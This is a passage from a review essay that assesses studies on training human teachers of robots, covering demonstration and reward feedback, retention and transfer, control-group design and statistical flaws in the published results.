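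The error measure also depends heavily on this fraction. On the physical arm, the target is at (23, 11) in the study's coordinates. If a teacher's arrows always pointed exactly at the target but covered 45 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 20, the robot would reach the target in fewer steps, but the error in its weights would be about 6.4. That is higher than the error of 5.1 for a robot with all its weights set to zero, which would never move.

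The published change and percentage imply that the guided group's average error before training was about 6.0. Some of these robots may therefore have reached the target quite well, only too fast. Others clearly didn't reach it. The paths Zhu and colleagues plot for one representative teacher in the control group remain far from the target. The guided group's final error, about 0.7, is low enough to show that the robot had learned nearly the intended policy, but the 88 per cent reduction probably exaggerates how much more useful the robots became.

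Another limitation, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the computer must already know the target weights to draw the ideal arrow. If the robot's designer knows those weights, nobody needs to teach the robot that skill. The arrows are therefore useful only as practice, in the hope that people will then teach better without them. Aoyama and Howard's score doesn't have this limitation and could stay on the screen permanently.

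### Correcting a demonstration without knowing the target

Other researchers have found ways to give feedback on the quality of a demonstration without knowing the ideal one. They look for features that would be faults in almost any task, rather than using machine teaching.

In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), people received feedback on whether the robot could physically carry out the motion they were demonstrating. Without it, people tracing a circle or inserting a peg often made motions that were infeasible for the robot. The paper reports that their motions stayed within the robot's speed limit when they had feedback. Haptic feedback, which people feel through touch, was particularly good at stopping them from moving too fast, probably because it arrived during the motion and they could slow down at once.

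Guidance could also add to people's workload, depending on the task. Haptic feedback alone made tracing the circle significantly more effortful and frustrating, while people inserting the peg reported the lowest workload on the performance scale with visual feedback. The King's group chose to show its arrows after each demonstration because earlier feedback might disrupt it. That was reasonable for a single arrow, which takes a moment to draw, but in a long movement the feedback would come only after the mistake was over.

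Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, also give feedback afterwards, to people who operate a robot remotely to record demonstrations. Novices often complete the task but include stalls, repeated corrections or movements close to the robot's joint limits. The system detects these from the robot's own measurements and turns them into written advice. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received the advice improved faster than the two who didn't. Because only one person received it, the gap could easily be due to individual differences.

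Feedback like this can improve a movement even when the computer has incomplete information about the movement's purpose. It can't replace the arrows, because a smooth and feasible movement may still be the wrong one. It also doesn't help the person decide which situations to demonstrate.

### Teaching with rewards instead of actions

In the third King's study, *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), the robot acts and the person rates what it did. The study uses this form of teaching because reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards, suits tasks with many steps better than copying does. The computer again picks the examples, each a position and a movement, and the teacher sets the reward by dragging a slider.

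The learner uses least-squares policy iteration. It estimates the value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward that the robot can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. For this arm, the value is a weighted sum of eight features, such as the squares of the position coordinates and the products of position and movement. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

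1. Evaluate the current policy. For each example, the value of the action taken should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what the robot would do next. The learner finds the weights that best satisfy these equations.
2. Improve the policy. In every state, the robot now prefers the action with the highest estimated value.

It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing. Each example supplies one equation for the eight unknown weights, so the learner needs at least eight examples. Sun and colleagues set the budget at eight. They too cite Liu and Zhu for this number, but the case here is simpler because the learner has no regularisation to fill in missing information.

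For the point-reaching skill, the ideal reward is

$$j = -0.01\,(\text{distance to target}^2 + \text{length of movement}^2)$$

with both lengths in millimetres. If the robot is 30 mm from the target and moves 40 mm, the reward is −25. Surprisingly, it is −25 whether the robot moves towards the target or directly away from it. The learner finds out that direction matters by looking at where the robot ends up, since a position closer to the target leads to smaller penalties later. The penalty on long movements keeps the robot's motion smooth, so even a single large jump that lands on the target gets a very low reward.

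Few people would guess these rules. A person would naturally give more reward for a movement in the right direction, and would be delighted if the robot reached the target in one jump. Sun and colleagues therefore introduce the rules one at a time, in five practice phases between the tests:

- P3: the robot makes movements of the same length towards the target from equally distant positions, and the rewards should all be equal.
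- P4: only the direction of the movement changes, and the reward should stay the same.
- P5: only the distance from the target changes.
- P6: only the length of the movement changes.
- P7: the computer presents random positions and movements, and the person has to combine what they have learned.

Participants in the guided group saw a blue bar showing the ideal reward next to their own red bar. The control group went through the same examples without the blue bar.

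The justification for showing the ideal reward resembles the earlier bound for actions. With the examples fixed, the error in the rewards gives an upper limit on the error in the weights for one evaluation step. But the learner then changes its policy, and wrong rewards can lead it to a different policy, whose evaluation uses different equations. Sun and colleagues' statement that the error in the weights is proportional to the error in the rewards is therefore too strong.

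Matching the blue bar isn't always necessary either. If a person always gave exactly half the ideal reward, all the estimated values would be halved, but the same actions would still rank highest. The robot would learn well despite the teacher's large reward error, so it makes sense that Sun and colleagues measure the robot's paths as well as the rewards.

They had ten people in each group and report no results from the guided phases. Their main figures are an 83 per cent reduction in reward error and an 89 per cent reduction in path error on the practised skill. These compare a test before the practice with one after it, when the blue bar was no longer shown.

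## Do the gains last after guidance stops, and do they carry over?

The arrows and reward bars from King's College London are useful only as practice, so their value depends on how well people teach afterwards. Once the guidance stops, people might be better at teaching the skill they practised (retention) or a skill they never had guidance on (transfer).

In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Aoyama and Howard (2021) used a simulated pendulum to test whether the gains last and whether they carry over. Zhu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues later did the same with robot arms. The table shows how much the guided groups changed between unguided tests before and after training.

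| Study | Retention: the practised skill | Transfer: a second skill | Delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and Howard, pendulum | Demonstration score up 3 points out of 100 | Demonstration score up 35 points | None reported |
| Zhu and colleagues, simulated arm | Weight error down 51.47% | Weight error down 50.03% | None reported |
| Zhu and colleagues, physical arm | Weight error down about 76% (derived) | Weight error down 77.34% | None reported |
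| Sun and colleagues, rewards | Reward error down 83%, path error down 89% | Reward error down 64%; path error down 70%, not significant | None reported |

The 76 per cent is calculated from the published means, as Zhu and colleagues give no percentage. They report that the guided group's error on the physical arm fell by 4.55. The starting error, inferred from their figures for the guided phase, was about 6.0, and 4.55 is 76 per cent of that.

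### The practised skill without the guidance

After the arrows were removed, the guided group kept about three quarters of its improvement in the simulation and 86 per cent on the physical arm. In the simulation, the group's average error was about 2.9 before training, 0.9 in the last guided episode and 1.4 without the arrows. On the arm, it fell from 6.0 to 0.7, then doubled to 1.45 as soon as the arrows disappeared.

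The control groups' errors changed by only 0.22 and 0.35. Zhu and colleagues don't report test statistics for these comparisons, but if the published ± figures are standard deviations and each group had 16 people, the t values are at least 5, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. Across the two experiments, the average reduction was about 64 per cent without the arrows, compared with 78.83 per cent in the last guided episode.

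The main figures from Sun and colleagues already describe retention. The robots' total penalty also fell by 98 per cent, while the control group showed no significant change on any measure. But Sun and colleagues compared each group with its own starting level, and report no direct test of whether the guided group improved more than the control group.

One of their p-values can't be right for the sample they had. They report a Wilcoxon test with $p = 9.78 \times 10^{-14}$ for the fall in reward error among ten guided teachers. This test ranks the changes between two measurements of the same people. If the training did nothing, each person would be equally likely to get better or worse, and the most extreme result is that all ten change in the same direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

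$$\frac{2}{2^{10}} \approx 0.002$$

Even a Wilcoxon test that treated the two sets of measurements as separate groups of ten couldn't produce a p-value below about 0.00001. But each person gave eight rewards per test, and with 80 pairs the minimum is about $8 \times 10^{-15}$, so Sun and colleagues probably counted every reward as an independent observation. One person's rewards aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands the penalty on long movements will repeat the mistake.

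The improvement could still be real. An 83 per cent reduction is large, and if all ten people improved, the correct p-value would be 0.002. The p-values for the robot's paths (0.013) and total penalty (0.006) are possible with ten people, and are better evidence that the training worked.

The pendulum study was much less encouraging. Participants picked two states of the pendulum, each an angle and a speed, and the computer supplied the correct torque for each with a little random noise, so the study tested only how well people choose states. The guided group's score rose by 39 points while the score was on the screen. When they later taught the same skill without seeing the score, they were only 3 points above where they had started. The robot's path error had hardly changed either.

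Aoyama and Howard conclude that there was little retention. That is the best reading of the average, but the average is imprecise because people varied so much. For a group of 16, the published standard deviation of 44 points gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −20 to +26 points, so on average people could have kept two thirds of the guided gain or become worse.

Differences between the studies might explain why the arrows had a more lasting effect than the score. The pendulum teachers had one guided phase, in which they submitted one pair of states. Zhu and colleagues' participants had eight guided episodes, or 40 corrected actions in the simulation and 24 on the arm. The arrows also showed the correct answer, whereas the score showed only how good the current answer was. The pendulum teachers could move the sliders and check the score as often as they liked before submitting,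 so they could reach a high score by trial and error without working out what made a pair good.

The timing of the tests also favoured the arrows. Zhu and colleagues tested the practised skill straight after the eighth guided episode, whereas the pendulum teachers and the participants in the reward study had to teach the other skill first.

### Retention over minutes

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is "retained over time", but all three protocols appear to describe single sessions, with the phases listed one after another and no mention of a break or return visit. The results support the claim that people can still teach better shortly after guidance stops, but they don't show how well someone would teach the robot a new task months later.

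The closest delayed test comes from *CANINE* (2026), which describes a system that coaches visually impaired people to walk with a robot guide dog. Five people returned two weeks after their coaching and walked both familiar and new routes. They retained some parts of the skill better than others, and had improved on one difficult part. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence because so few people came back. These people were also learning to use a robot rather than to teach one, and the physical habits involved may last for more or less time than knowledge of which examples a learning algorithm needs.

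A study planned at Georgia Tech would follow people teaching robots over a longer period. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol with three visits to a house that serves as a laboratory. The participants will be people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, family and neighbours. At the first visit, one group will practise breaking household tasks into skills and then watch videos of an expert doing the same. The other group will skip that visit. Both groups will teach a pair of robot arms at the second and third visits, and at the third they will teach tasks they have defined themselves.

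That design can show whether training helps on a later day and with tasks the researchers didn't choose, neither of which the King's studies tested. But the automated feedback stays available at both later visits, so the study can't test whether people retain what they learn from it. The trained group will also have had one more visit to practise. The same paper cites evidence that people get better at guiding a robot by hand over several sessions, so practice alone could produce a difference. The planned analysis adjusts for the number of visits, but adding a group that practised at the first visit without the videos would separate the effects of training and practice more cleanly.

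### Transfer without retention

In the pendulum study, the guided group barely improved on the skill they had practised with the score. Strangely, they improved by 35 points on a second skill for which they had never seen a score. The control group's score on the second skill fell by 1 point, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = .029). Aoyama and Howard suggest that the guidance taught people something general about choosing good demonstrations.

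If so, it should also have helped with the practised skill, because the ideal pair of states is the same for both skills. In one state the pendulum is horizontal and at rest, and in the other it is vertical and moving at the top speed on the scale. Someone who had learned that pair, or the principle behind it, could have scored 100 on both tests.

People may have chosen states by watching the behaviour they were supposed to teach. The first skill was a steady swing, and the second was a quick movement that stops without overshooting. People's natural choices may have been worse for the quick movement, which would have left them more room to improve. For instance, that movement starts and ends at rest, and a pair of states scores zero if the pendulum is at rest in both. The paper reports changes in the score but not the starting levels, so this explanation is a guess.

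Chance is just as plausible an explanation. The p-value of .029 is one of several from the same small experiment, and it wouldn't be significant after a correction even for the three comparisons of demonstration scores. Participants taught the second skill twice after the guidance, once immediately and once at the end, but Aoyama and Howard report only the later test. If the score was already high in the first test, the guidance probably had an effect that for some reason didn't show on the practised skill. If it rose only at the end, the explanation would have to include something that happened after the first test.

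The results for the robot's movements on the second skill are inconclusive. The path error fell by 0.52 in the guided group and 0.17 in the control group. The paper reports no test of that difference, but the published standard deviations give a p-value of about .4.

### How new were the new skills?

In both arm studies, the practised skill was reaching a point and the new skill was reaching a line, with the same robot, features and interface. Zhu and colleagues liken these skills to placing goods on a pallet and on a conveyor belt, but the robot learns both by setting the same few weights.

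In the simulation, half of the new skill was identical to the practised one. The practised skill brings the arm's tip to rest at (0.8, 1.2), and the new skill brings it to rest anywhere on the vertical line $r_1 = 0.8$. The correct horizontal force is $0.8 - r_1 - \dot r_1$ for both skills. Only the vertical force changes, from $1.2 - r_2 - \dot r_2$ to $-\dot r_2$.

Suppose a teacher didn't notice that the task had changed and taught the first skill again, perfectly. Two of the robot's ten weights would be wrong, one by 1 and the other by 1.2, which gives an error of

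$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.56$$

After training, the guided group's average error on the new skill was about 1.47, a reduction of 50.03 per cent. Perfectly teaching the first skill instead would have given an error of 1.56, a reduction of 47 per cent. Because these results are so close, this is a weak test of transfer. The participants still probably adapted to some extent, since their teaching of the first skill was imperfect and repeating it would have given an error above 1.56.

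The physical arm provides better evidence that people changed what they taught. Its line was tilted, and repeating the first skill would have given an error of 5.1. The guided group's error fell from about 8.2 to 1.85. The control group's error rose by 2.21, which accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between the groups.

However, that final error of 1.85 is hard to interpret. The correct weights for the tilted line are all small, so a robot that had learned nothing, with every weight at zero, would have an error of only 0.2 even though it would never move. The average robot taught by a trained person had about nine times that error.

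The constant terms in the policy cause most of this problem. Someone might always aim at one spot on the line, such as (20, 10), instead of the nearest point, and move the arm a fifth of the way there at each step. The robot would reach the line from any starting position, but its weight error would be about 4.5. The weight error is therefore a poor guide to how well the robot moves, as it was for the practised skill. Zhu and colleagues plot the robot's paths for one representative trained teacher and describe them as a success, but report no measure of movement for the whole group.

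People most likely carried over the robot's convention for actions. On the physical arm, the correct movement in both skills covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so people who had learned to shorten their arrows could also shorten the line. The convention is useful for any later task with the same robot and the same preferred speed. It would be misleading on a robot whose correct movement covers a third of the distance, and it is little help in teaching a task such as pouring or folding, where distance to a target isn't the main thing.

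The new skill in the reward study was just as close to the old one. The ideal reward for reaching the line is

$$j = -0.01\,(\text{distance to line}^2 + \text{length of movement}^2)$$

which is the formula for the practised skill with the line in place of the point. The line even passes through the old target. Everything that people learned in practice about direction and length still applied. In the test, someone who went on using the old rule would have been too harsh by about 4 points per example on average, on a slider that goes down to −100.

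### Better rewards, but not reliably better robots

According to the abstract of the reward study, the guidance improved robot performance by 70 per cent on a skill that people hadn't trained on. That improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = .27), and neither was the 91 per cent reduction in the robots' total penalty (p = .16). People's rewards for the new skill did become 64 per cent more accurate, although the reported p-value of $4.73 \times 10^{-9}$ is again impossible for ten people.

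Sun and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to reward ambiguity. Several policies can earn the same total reward when the target is a line, so the researchers think comparing paths or totals is a less sensitive test of the teaching.

This explanation works better for the paths than for the totals. A robot could reach the line at a different place from the ideal robot and still do the job well, yet have a high path error. The total penalty doesn't have this problem, because an unusual policy that earns the same reward as the ideal one gets the same total. The totals more likely showed no significant result because the group was small and its results were very uneven. With ten people, a large average reduction can be non-significant if a few robots improve enormously while others stay the same or get worse.

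Sun and colleagues planned the sample size for a 10 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected. The study was therefore unlikely to detect a modest change in robot behaviour.

None of the three King's studies shows a statistically reliable improvement in how the robot moves when a trained person teaches it a second skill. The pendulum and reward studies measured movement and found no clear difference, while the arm study measured weights instead of movement. There is stronger evidence that people's demonstrations and rewards improved than that the robots did.

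### Teachers trained on actions and teachers trained on rewards

Sun and colleagues also compared two kinds of training. They recruited ten more people and trained them to teach the point-reaching skill with Zhu and colleagues' arrows. They then let the robots taught by each group run for up to 400 steps, or four seconds, and compared their paths with the ideal ones.

The robots taught with actions stayed closer to the ideal path in short runs, but the robots taught with rewards stayed closer after 279 steps on the practised skill and after only 69 on the new one. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reward teaching gives more stable long-term behaviour.

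The reward-taught robots might do well over long runs for a simpler reason. Their eight features include no constant term, so the policy they learn can only be a multiple of the robot's current position. If such a robot settles at one point, that point is the centre of the workspace, where the target was, regardless of what the robot was taught. The line for the second skill also passes through the centre.

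A robot taught with actions has no such help if it uses the features from Zhu and colleagues' arm study, which include a constant. A small mistake in the constant makes the robot settle beside the target, and the longer the run, the more of the average error comes from this offset. It is unclear from the paper which features the action learner used. Moving the target away from the centre would show whether the advantage comes from rewards or from the features.

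The comparison also has ordinary weaknesses. The action-trained teachers were a separate cohort instead of a randomly assigned group, and the paper gives means and standard deviations but no statistical test.

### A study from outside King's College

*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) tested retention and transfer with a different kind of guidance. Twenty-six people at a university in Amsterdam used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube around an obstacle. They first gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose. The robot then requested ten from positions it chose. Afterwards, people chose the positions again for ten more demonstrations, and then for a final ten with an extra obstacle.

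Half of the participants worked with a robot that asked for easy cases first, with the cube close to the goal, and gradually moved it further away. The other half worked with a robot that asked for help where its estimates were least certain. Between the two unguided rounds, the robot's success rate rose by a median of 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other group (p < .05). With the extra obstacle, the median success rate was 45 per cent in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other (p < .01).

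Seven of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group said they had adopted an order of increasing difficulty. This is the clearest report in these studies of people adopting a strategy from the robot. However, they could easily have noticed this strategy themselves, because the display marked each starting position the robot had requested.

The success rates are less informative, because each group's demonstrations went into a different learning algorithm. Hou and colleagues had already tested both algorithms on demonstrations from the same expert. The easy-to-hard algorithm reached 100 per cent on the practised task and over 90 per cent with the extra obstacle, while the other reached about 40 per cent on both. The groups' success rates would therefore have differed even if they had taught equally well. Also, if a robot fails both before and after the guidance, we can't tell from its success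 rate whether its teacher has improved.

The study had no group that practised without guidance, and nobody taught the version with the extra obstacle before the training. The 45 per cent therefore measures how well people taught that task afterwards, but does not establish that they had got better at it.

*Teaching the Teacher* (2026) provides evidence of a different kind of generalisation, in which the robot's skills carry over to new tasks. Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues gave 48 people various combinations of feedback while they taught a robot arm to set a table and mix potting soil. When people received both written advice on planning and augmented-reality previews of the robot's movements, the robot completed 56 per cent of the work across old and new tasks, compared with 19 per cent when they could only replay the skills on the robot. People had the feedback throughout, so the study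 doesn't show whether they could have taught as well without it.

### Which teachers benefit?

Some people may not have benefited from the guidance, despite the average gains. In the pendulum study, the guided group improved by an average of 35 points on the second skill, with a standard deviation of 31. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about one person in eight got no better. On the practised skill, the average improvement was 3 points and the standard deviation was 44, so nearly half would have got no better.

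The arrows seem to have helped almost everyone. The same calculation for the simulated arm suggests that only about one guided person in 28 failed to improve on the practised skill, or fewer than one in a group of 16. The proportion would be even smaller for the physical arm. This may be the arrows' main advantage over the score, since a designer who doesn't know the owner needs guidance that works for most people.

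None of the three papers reports whether the weakest teachers gained the most, or whether age or background made a difference. The groups were too small to answer these questions, because the researchers sized them to detect a large difference between group averages. Aoyama and Howard also removed values more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is common practice and, judging by the degrees of freedom, probably removed only one value from one comparison. But in a study of novices, an extreme value may come from someone who completely misunderstood the instructions, and a designer would want to know about that person.

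The participants were fairly similar to one another. The novices in Zhu and colleagues' two experiments were 28 and 26 years old on average, and those who taught table setting and soil mixing were 26 on average. The participants in Amsterdam were all under 40, and 18 of the 26 had some experience with machine learning, including ten who had a lot. Sena and Howard's nursery workers already knew the job they were teaching, so they are closer to the people who might one day train robots at work, but they received feedback in every session. None of these studies reports separate results for children or older adults.

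A little evidence exists on how experience affects teaching. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) had 40 people teach objects to a mobile robot over 200 sessions, without the King's kind of guidance. Teaching styles varied widely, and experts taught differently from non-experts, but the difference in style didn't affect how well the robot learned. This suggests that expertise in robotics doesn't automatically make people choose better examples. However, the participants were all university students between 18 and 37, so the non-experts may not have differed much from the experts.

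Experience and attitude might still affect whether people use the help offered. In *Teaching the Teacher*, participants with more robotics experience used the augmented-reality previews more often, and those with negative attitudes towards robots used them less. People who used the previews more also tended to have more successful robots. If these patterns are real, optional guidance could mostly benefit the people who need it least.

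The evidence for these correlations is weaker than it looks from the p-values, for the same reason as in the reward study. Moorman and colleagues report p < .001 for the link between experience and use of the previews, with 288 observations, but only 24 participants had access to the previews. The correlation is 0.23, and with one observation per person it would have to be about 0.40 to be significant. The correlation with negative attitudes, at −0.26, would not be significant either.

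## Would any instruction or feedback do as well?

Most of the studies compared guided teachers with people who received no advice about examples. But the guided teachers had more to read, and they could tell that the researchers cared about which examples they chose. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first test, the experimenter also repeated the strategy and answered questions about it. Any of this could make people teach more carefully, even if the advice were no better than any other.

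### A fairer control group

A better experiment would give two groups advice of the same length. One group would read instructions derived from the theory, such as the steps for teaching "angry face". The other would read generic advice to start with clear cases, show plenty of variety, and check what the robot has learned. Both groups would have the same time, reminders and chances to ask questions, and the researchers would compare the robots after the same number of examples. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would probably come from making people think about their teaching, and designers could write guidance without the mathematics.

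Such an experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. It would need about 64 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and many of the studies had between 10 and 20. The difference would also be harder to detect, because two groups that both receive advice will probably differ by less than a guided group and an unguided one.

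Cakmak and Thomaz told one group to use as few examples as possible, and the group's examples were no better for it. This is the closest their work comes to testing whether any instruction would do as well, but the instruction included no advice about which examples to choose.

Even if advice derived from the theory worked better than generic advice, people might be able to come up with the same advice without the theory. "Change one thing at a time" is a familiar rule for experiments, and some of the unguided face teachers worked out part of the optimal algorithm themselves.

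### Watching what the robot does

Zhu and colleagues' control groups also watched the robot carry out what it had learned, but they weren't shown the ideal arrows and hardly improved. Practice and seeing the result weren't enough for most people in that task.

This is probably because the teacher can't tell from the robot's path which action was wrong. The path depends on all the weights, which depend on all the arrows, so if the robot overshoots, the teacher may have drawn one arrow badly or made all of them too long. The ideal arrow removes this doubt by giving the teacher the answer. The comparison therefore shows that correct answers help more than outcomes do, but it doesn't show that derived advice helps more than other advice.

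Sun and colleagues take their control group's non-significant results as a sign that practice alone had no effect. That inference is too strong, because a group of ten could have improved moderately without any test detecting it.

Showing teachers the results works better when the results indicate what to do next. In Sena and Howard's maze, for example, teachers could use a red patch on the picture to choose their next demonstration.

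*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) compared two kinds of feedback. Three groups of 50 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. One group received no feedback, and another received feedback on the robot's performance. The third received feedback from a system that used a language model to read each teacher's description of what they were trying to teach, then compared this with what the robot had learned.

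The paper reports that feedback on intentions worked significantly better than either performance feedback or no feedback. Because two groups received feedback, extra attention is a less likely explanation for the result than in most of these studies. However, the feedback on intentions didn't come from a theory of optimal examples, and it requires a designer who can list every concept the robot might learn.

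The feedback depends on a mismatch score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{number of intended concepts the robot learned}}{\text{number of concepts the robot learned}}$$

If the robot learns nothing, the score is 1. One of the paper's examples doesn't fit this formula. A teacher wants to show different shapes and colours but picks tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only the rule about colours. Richter and colleagues score this as 0.5, but the formula gives 0, because the teacher intended the one concept the robot learned. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5. If the software used the printed formula, this teacher would have seen a score that means everything had gone well.

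### Advice from experienced teachers

A designer without a theorem to work from could watch good teachers and copy what they do. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos, in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, tried this with a program that classifies articles. (They use "machine teaching" in a different sense, to mean building a model by labelling examples and explaining the labels.) The teacher chooses how to find the next article, labels it, and writes lists of keywords that help explain the labels.

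Six experts each spent 35 minutes teaching the program to recognise articles about films and television. A few days later, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained their decisions. They typically started with clear positive examples from a keyword search and randomly selected negative ones. Next they labelled articles that the model classified with low confidence. Once it separated the two classes well, they looked for articles it would misclassify.

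Wall and colleagues turned these habits into 12 notifications, which a hidden experimenter sent according to fixed rules. The experimenter first asked the teacher to find and label ten positive examples, and later recommended uncertain articles if more than a tenth of the model's scores were in the middle of the range.

In the main study, 24 novices had 45 minutes to build a classifier for articles about travel, with or without the notifications. Three experts did the same task for comparison.

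| | Unguided novices | Guided novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median F-score (1 is perfect) | 0.2238 | 0.2403 | 0.2938 |
| Average number of articles labelled | 64 | 72 | 91 |
| Median mental demand (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Median effort (same scale) | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Median frustration (same scale) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The guided novices' models were not significantly better (p = .34). According to the abstract, guided people felt the task took less effort and was less mentally demanding, but neither difference was significant (p = .58 for effort and p = .087 for mental demand). The results hint at lower mental demand but give almost no evidence of lower effort.

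This doesn't show that advice from experts is useless, because with about 12 people per group, the study was likely to detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. The unguided novices had also watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz, so they were much better prepared than most control groups in this field. The study therefore tests whether the notifications add anything to a short course.

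All the models were poor, including the experts', and Wall and colleagues think 45 minutes was too short to build a good one. Choosing articles may not have been the main difficulty. People who wrote more keyword lists tended to build worse models (r = −0.47), probably because the lists fitted the training articles too closely. The notifications prompted people to write and test lists but did little to help them make the lists more general.

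Expert advice and derived advice also overlap. The experts looked for articles near the boundary between the classes, as the borderline heuristic recommends, but only after showing some clear examples. Comparing the two directly would mostly test whether those clear examples are worth the time.

### A manual, a tutorial or a video

Even good advice can fail if people don't read it. In *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, Cakmak and Takayama studied how to present instructions to people left alone with a PR2, a two-armed robot. Users programmed it by moving its arms, saving poses with spoken commands, and telling it to run through the poses in order. The instructions explained how to operate the system but not which examples to choose, and the robot only replayed what it had recorded.

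All 30 participants had a one-page manual. Ten had nothing else, ten also had a written tutorial with step-by-step exercises, and ten also had a video under four minutes long of someone doing those exercises. The participants then tried to program four skills. Three involved moving a pill bottle and one involved folding a towel.

The video group completed 38 of its 40 skills, the manual-only group 31 and the tutorial group 28. One person in the video group called for technical support, as did four in the tutorial group and eight in the manual-only group. People spent a little under six minutes on either the video or the tutorial. Everyone finished the video, but only two of the ten people with the tutorial reached its last step. The speech recognition often failed, which made written steps hard to follow.

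The video helped most at the start. People who had seen it programmed the first skill in about four minutes, compared with 12 for those with only the manual. By the third skill, the manual-only group was faster, at five minutes compared with ten. The video group spent six minutes less programming in total, but this difference wasn't significant, and watching the video took about six minutes. Cakmak and Takayama suggest that the video's effect may be superficial and that trial and error matters in the end.

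A fair comparison would need to present derived and generic advice in the same format, because two groups can spend equal time on their instructions and still take in very different amounts. The result is also a problem for algorithmic guidance, which resembles the tutorial. A video of someone teaching "angry face" correctly might prevent some of the mistakes people made with the written steps.

### A robot that shows its guess

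Perhaps people wouldn't need advice about examples if they could see what the robot currently believed. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this with a tidying task in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. As soon as the teacher picked an object, the learner indicated which bin it expected the object to go into. The teacher then put it in the correct bin, and the learner updated its beliefs.

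Like Cakmak and Lopes's route learner, this one infers the weights $\theta$ of a reward from the teacher's choices. It keeps a belief $b(\theta)$ about how likely each set of weights is, and predicts the action

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \int p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $s$ is the current situation. In words, it considers every possible set of weights, works out how likely the teacher would be to choose each bin under those weights, and picks the bin with the highest average. It can also show how confident it is by moving towards the bin faster or more slowly.

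Huang and colleagues first ran simulations with computational teachers. This feedback did not help a teacher that already had a perfect model of the learner. It led to better examples only when the learner could learn the task but started with a bias missing from the teacher's model.

They then recruited 87 people online. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught one kind of learner, first without feedback and then with it.

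| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned |
|---|---|
| No initial preference | No significant difference |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | Improved |
| Unable to represent shape | Got worse |

People teaching the biased learner could see it heading for the nearest bin with an outer-ring object, so they showed it more of those objects without being told to. People did the same with the learner that couldn't represent shape, and kept going for longer, although it could never learn the rule. The extra examples probably disrupted the distance rule it could have learned. The feedback did help people realise how little this learner understood, which would be useful to someone deciding whether to trust it.

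Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. Huang and colleagues chose this order because seeing the feedback first would have revealed how the robot learns. The pattern across the three learners makes practice an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped with the unbiased learner too, unless people were already teaching that learner about as well as they could. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test of learning performance apparently treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent. It has 1,925 degrees of freedom, far more than 87 people teaching twice could provide.

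In a second study, 17 students taught a real PR2 with the biased starting belief. The robot showed its guess by turning its head towards a bin, but the researchers didn't explain what this meant. Nine people worked it out, and their teaching improved (p = .01). The other eight, who thought the robot was nodding or watching where the object came from, didn't improve. Hardly anyone noticed the changes in speed meant to show its confidence. The nine who understood the gaze may have been better at working out what the robot needed anyway, so the result doesn't prove that explaining it would have helped the others.

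### Letting the learner ask for the rest

People in the ice-cream experiment had the most trouble with near-misses. In *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz addressed this by letting the learner ask for near-misses itself. For conjunctions, splitting the work this way requires no extra examples.

Suppose $r$ of the $n$ features are relevant. After two ideal positive examples, only those $r$ are still in doubt. For each one, the learner asks about an object with only that feature changed. The answer is "no", which is as informative as a near-miss from the teacher, so after $r$ questions only the correct rule is left. The total is $r+2$ examples, the same as for an optimal teacher.

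The learner couldn't replace the second positive example as efficiently, because it doesn't know which features are safe to change together. It would have to start from one positive example and test the features one by one, which takes $n+1$ examples in total. For the 16-feature angry face, that is 17 examples instead of four.

Cakmak and Thomaz tested this with two groups of ten people. Both had an "Any questions?" button that made the learner ask about an object. One group could use it however they liked. The other was given the first two steps of the optimal strategy and told to use the button after that.

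Everyone in the second group taught the concept completely, with an optimal or nearly optimal number of examples. In the earlier experiment, only three of the ten people who received the whole strategy did so. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = .003), although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments. With the button, people didn't have to remember which features had already changed, and they could tell when to stop because they could keep pressing it until the learner had no more questions.

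The second group's examples were also significantly more informative than those of people who had the button but not the advice. This comparison is one of the better tests of derived advice, because both groups had the same interface and the same help from the learner, but it lacks a group given two sentences of generic advice.

Cakmak and Thomaz leave open whether the same division works for other kinds of concept. In the threshold problem, it would at least reduce the harm from imprecise teaching. A teacher who shows objects 632 and 642 instead of 637 and 638 leaves ten possible boundaries, and the learner can find the right one with at most four questions. The learner then needs at most six examples in total, compared with two from a perfect teacher and ten if it works alone.

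### What each approach costs

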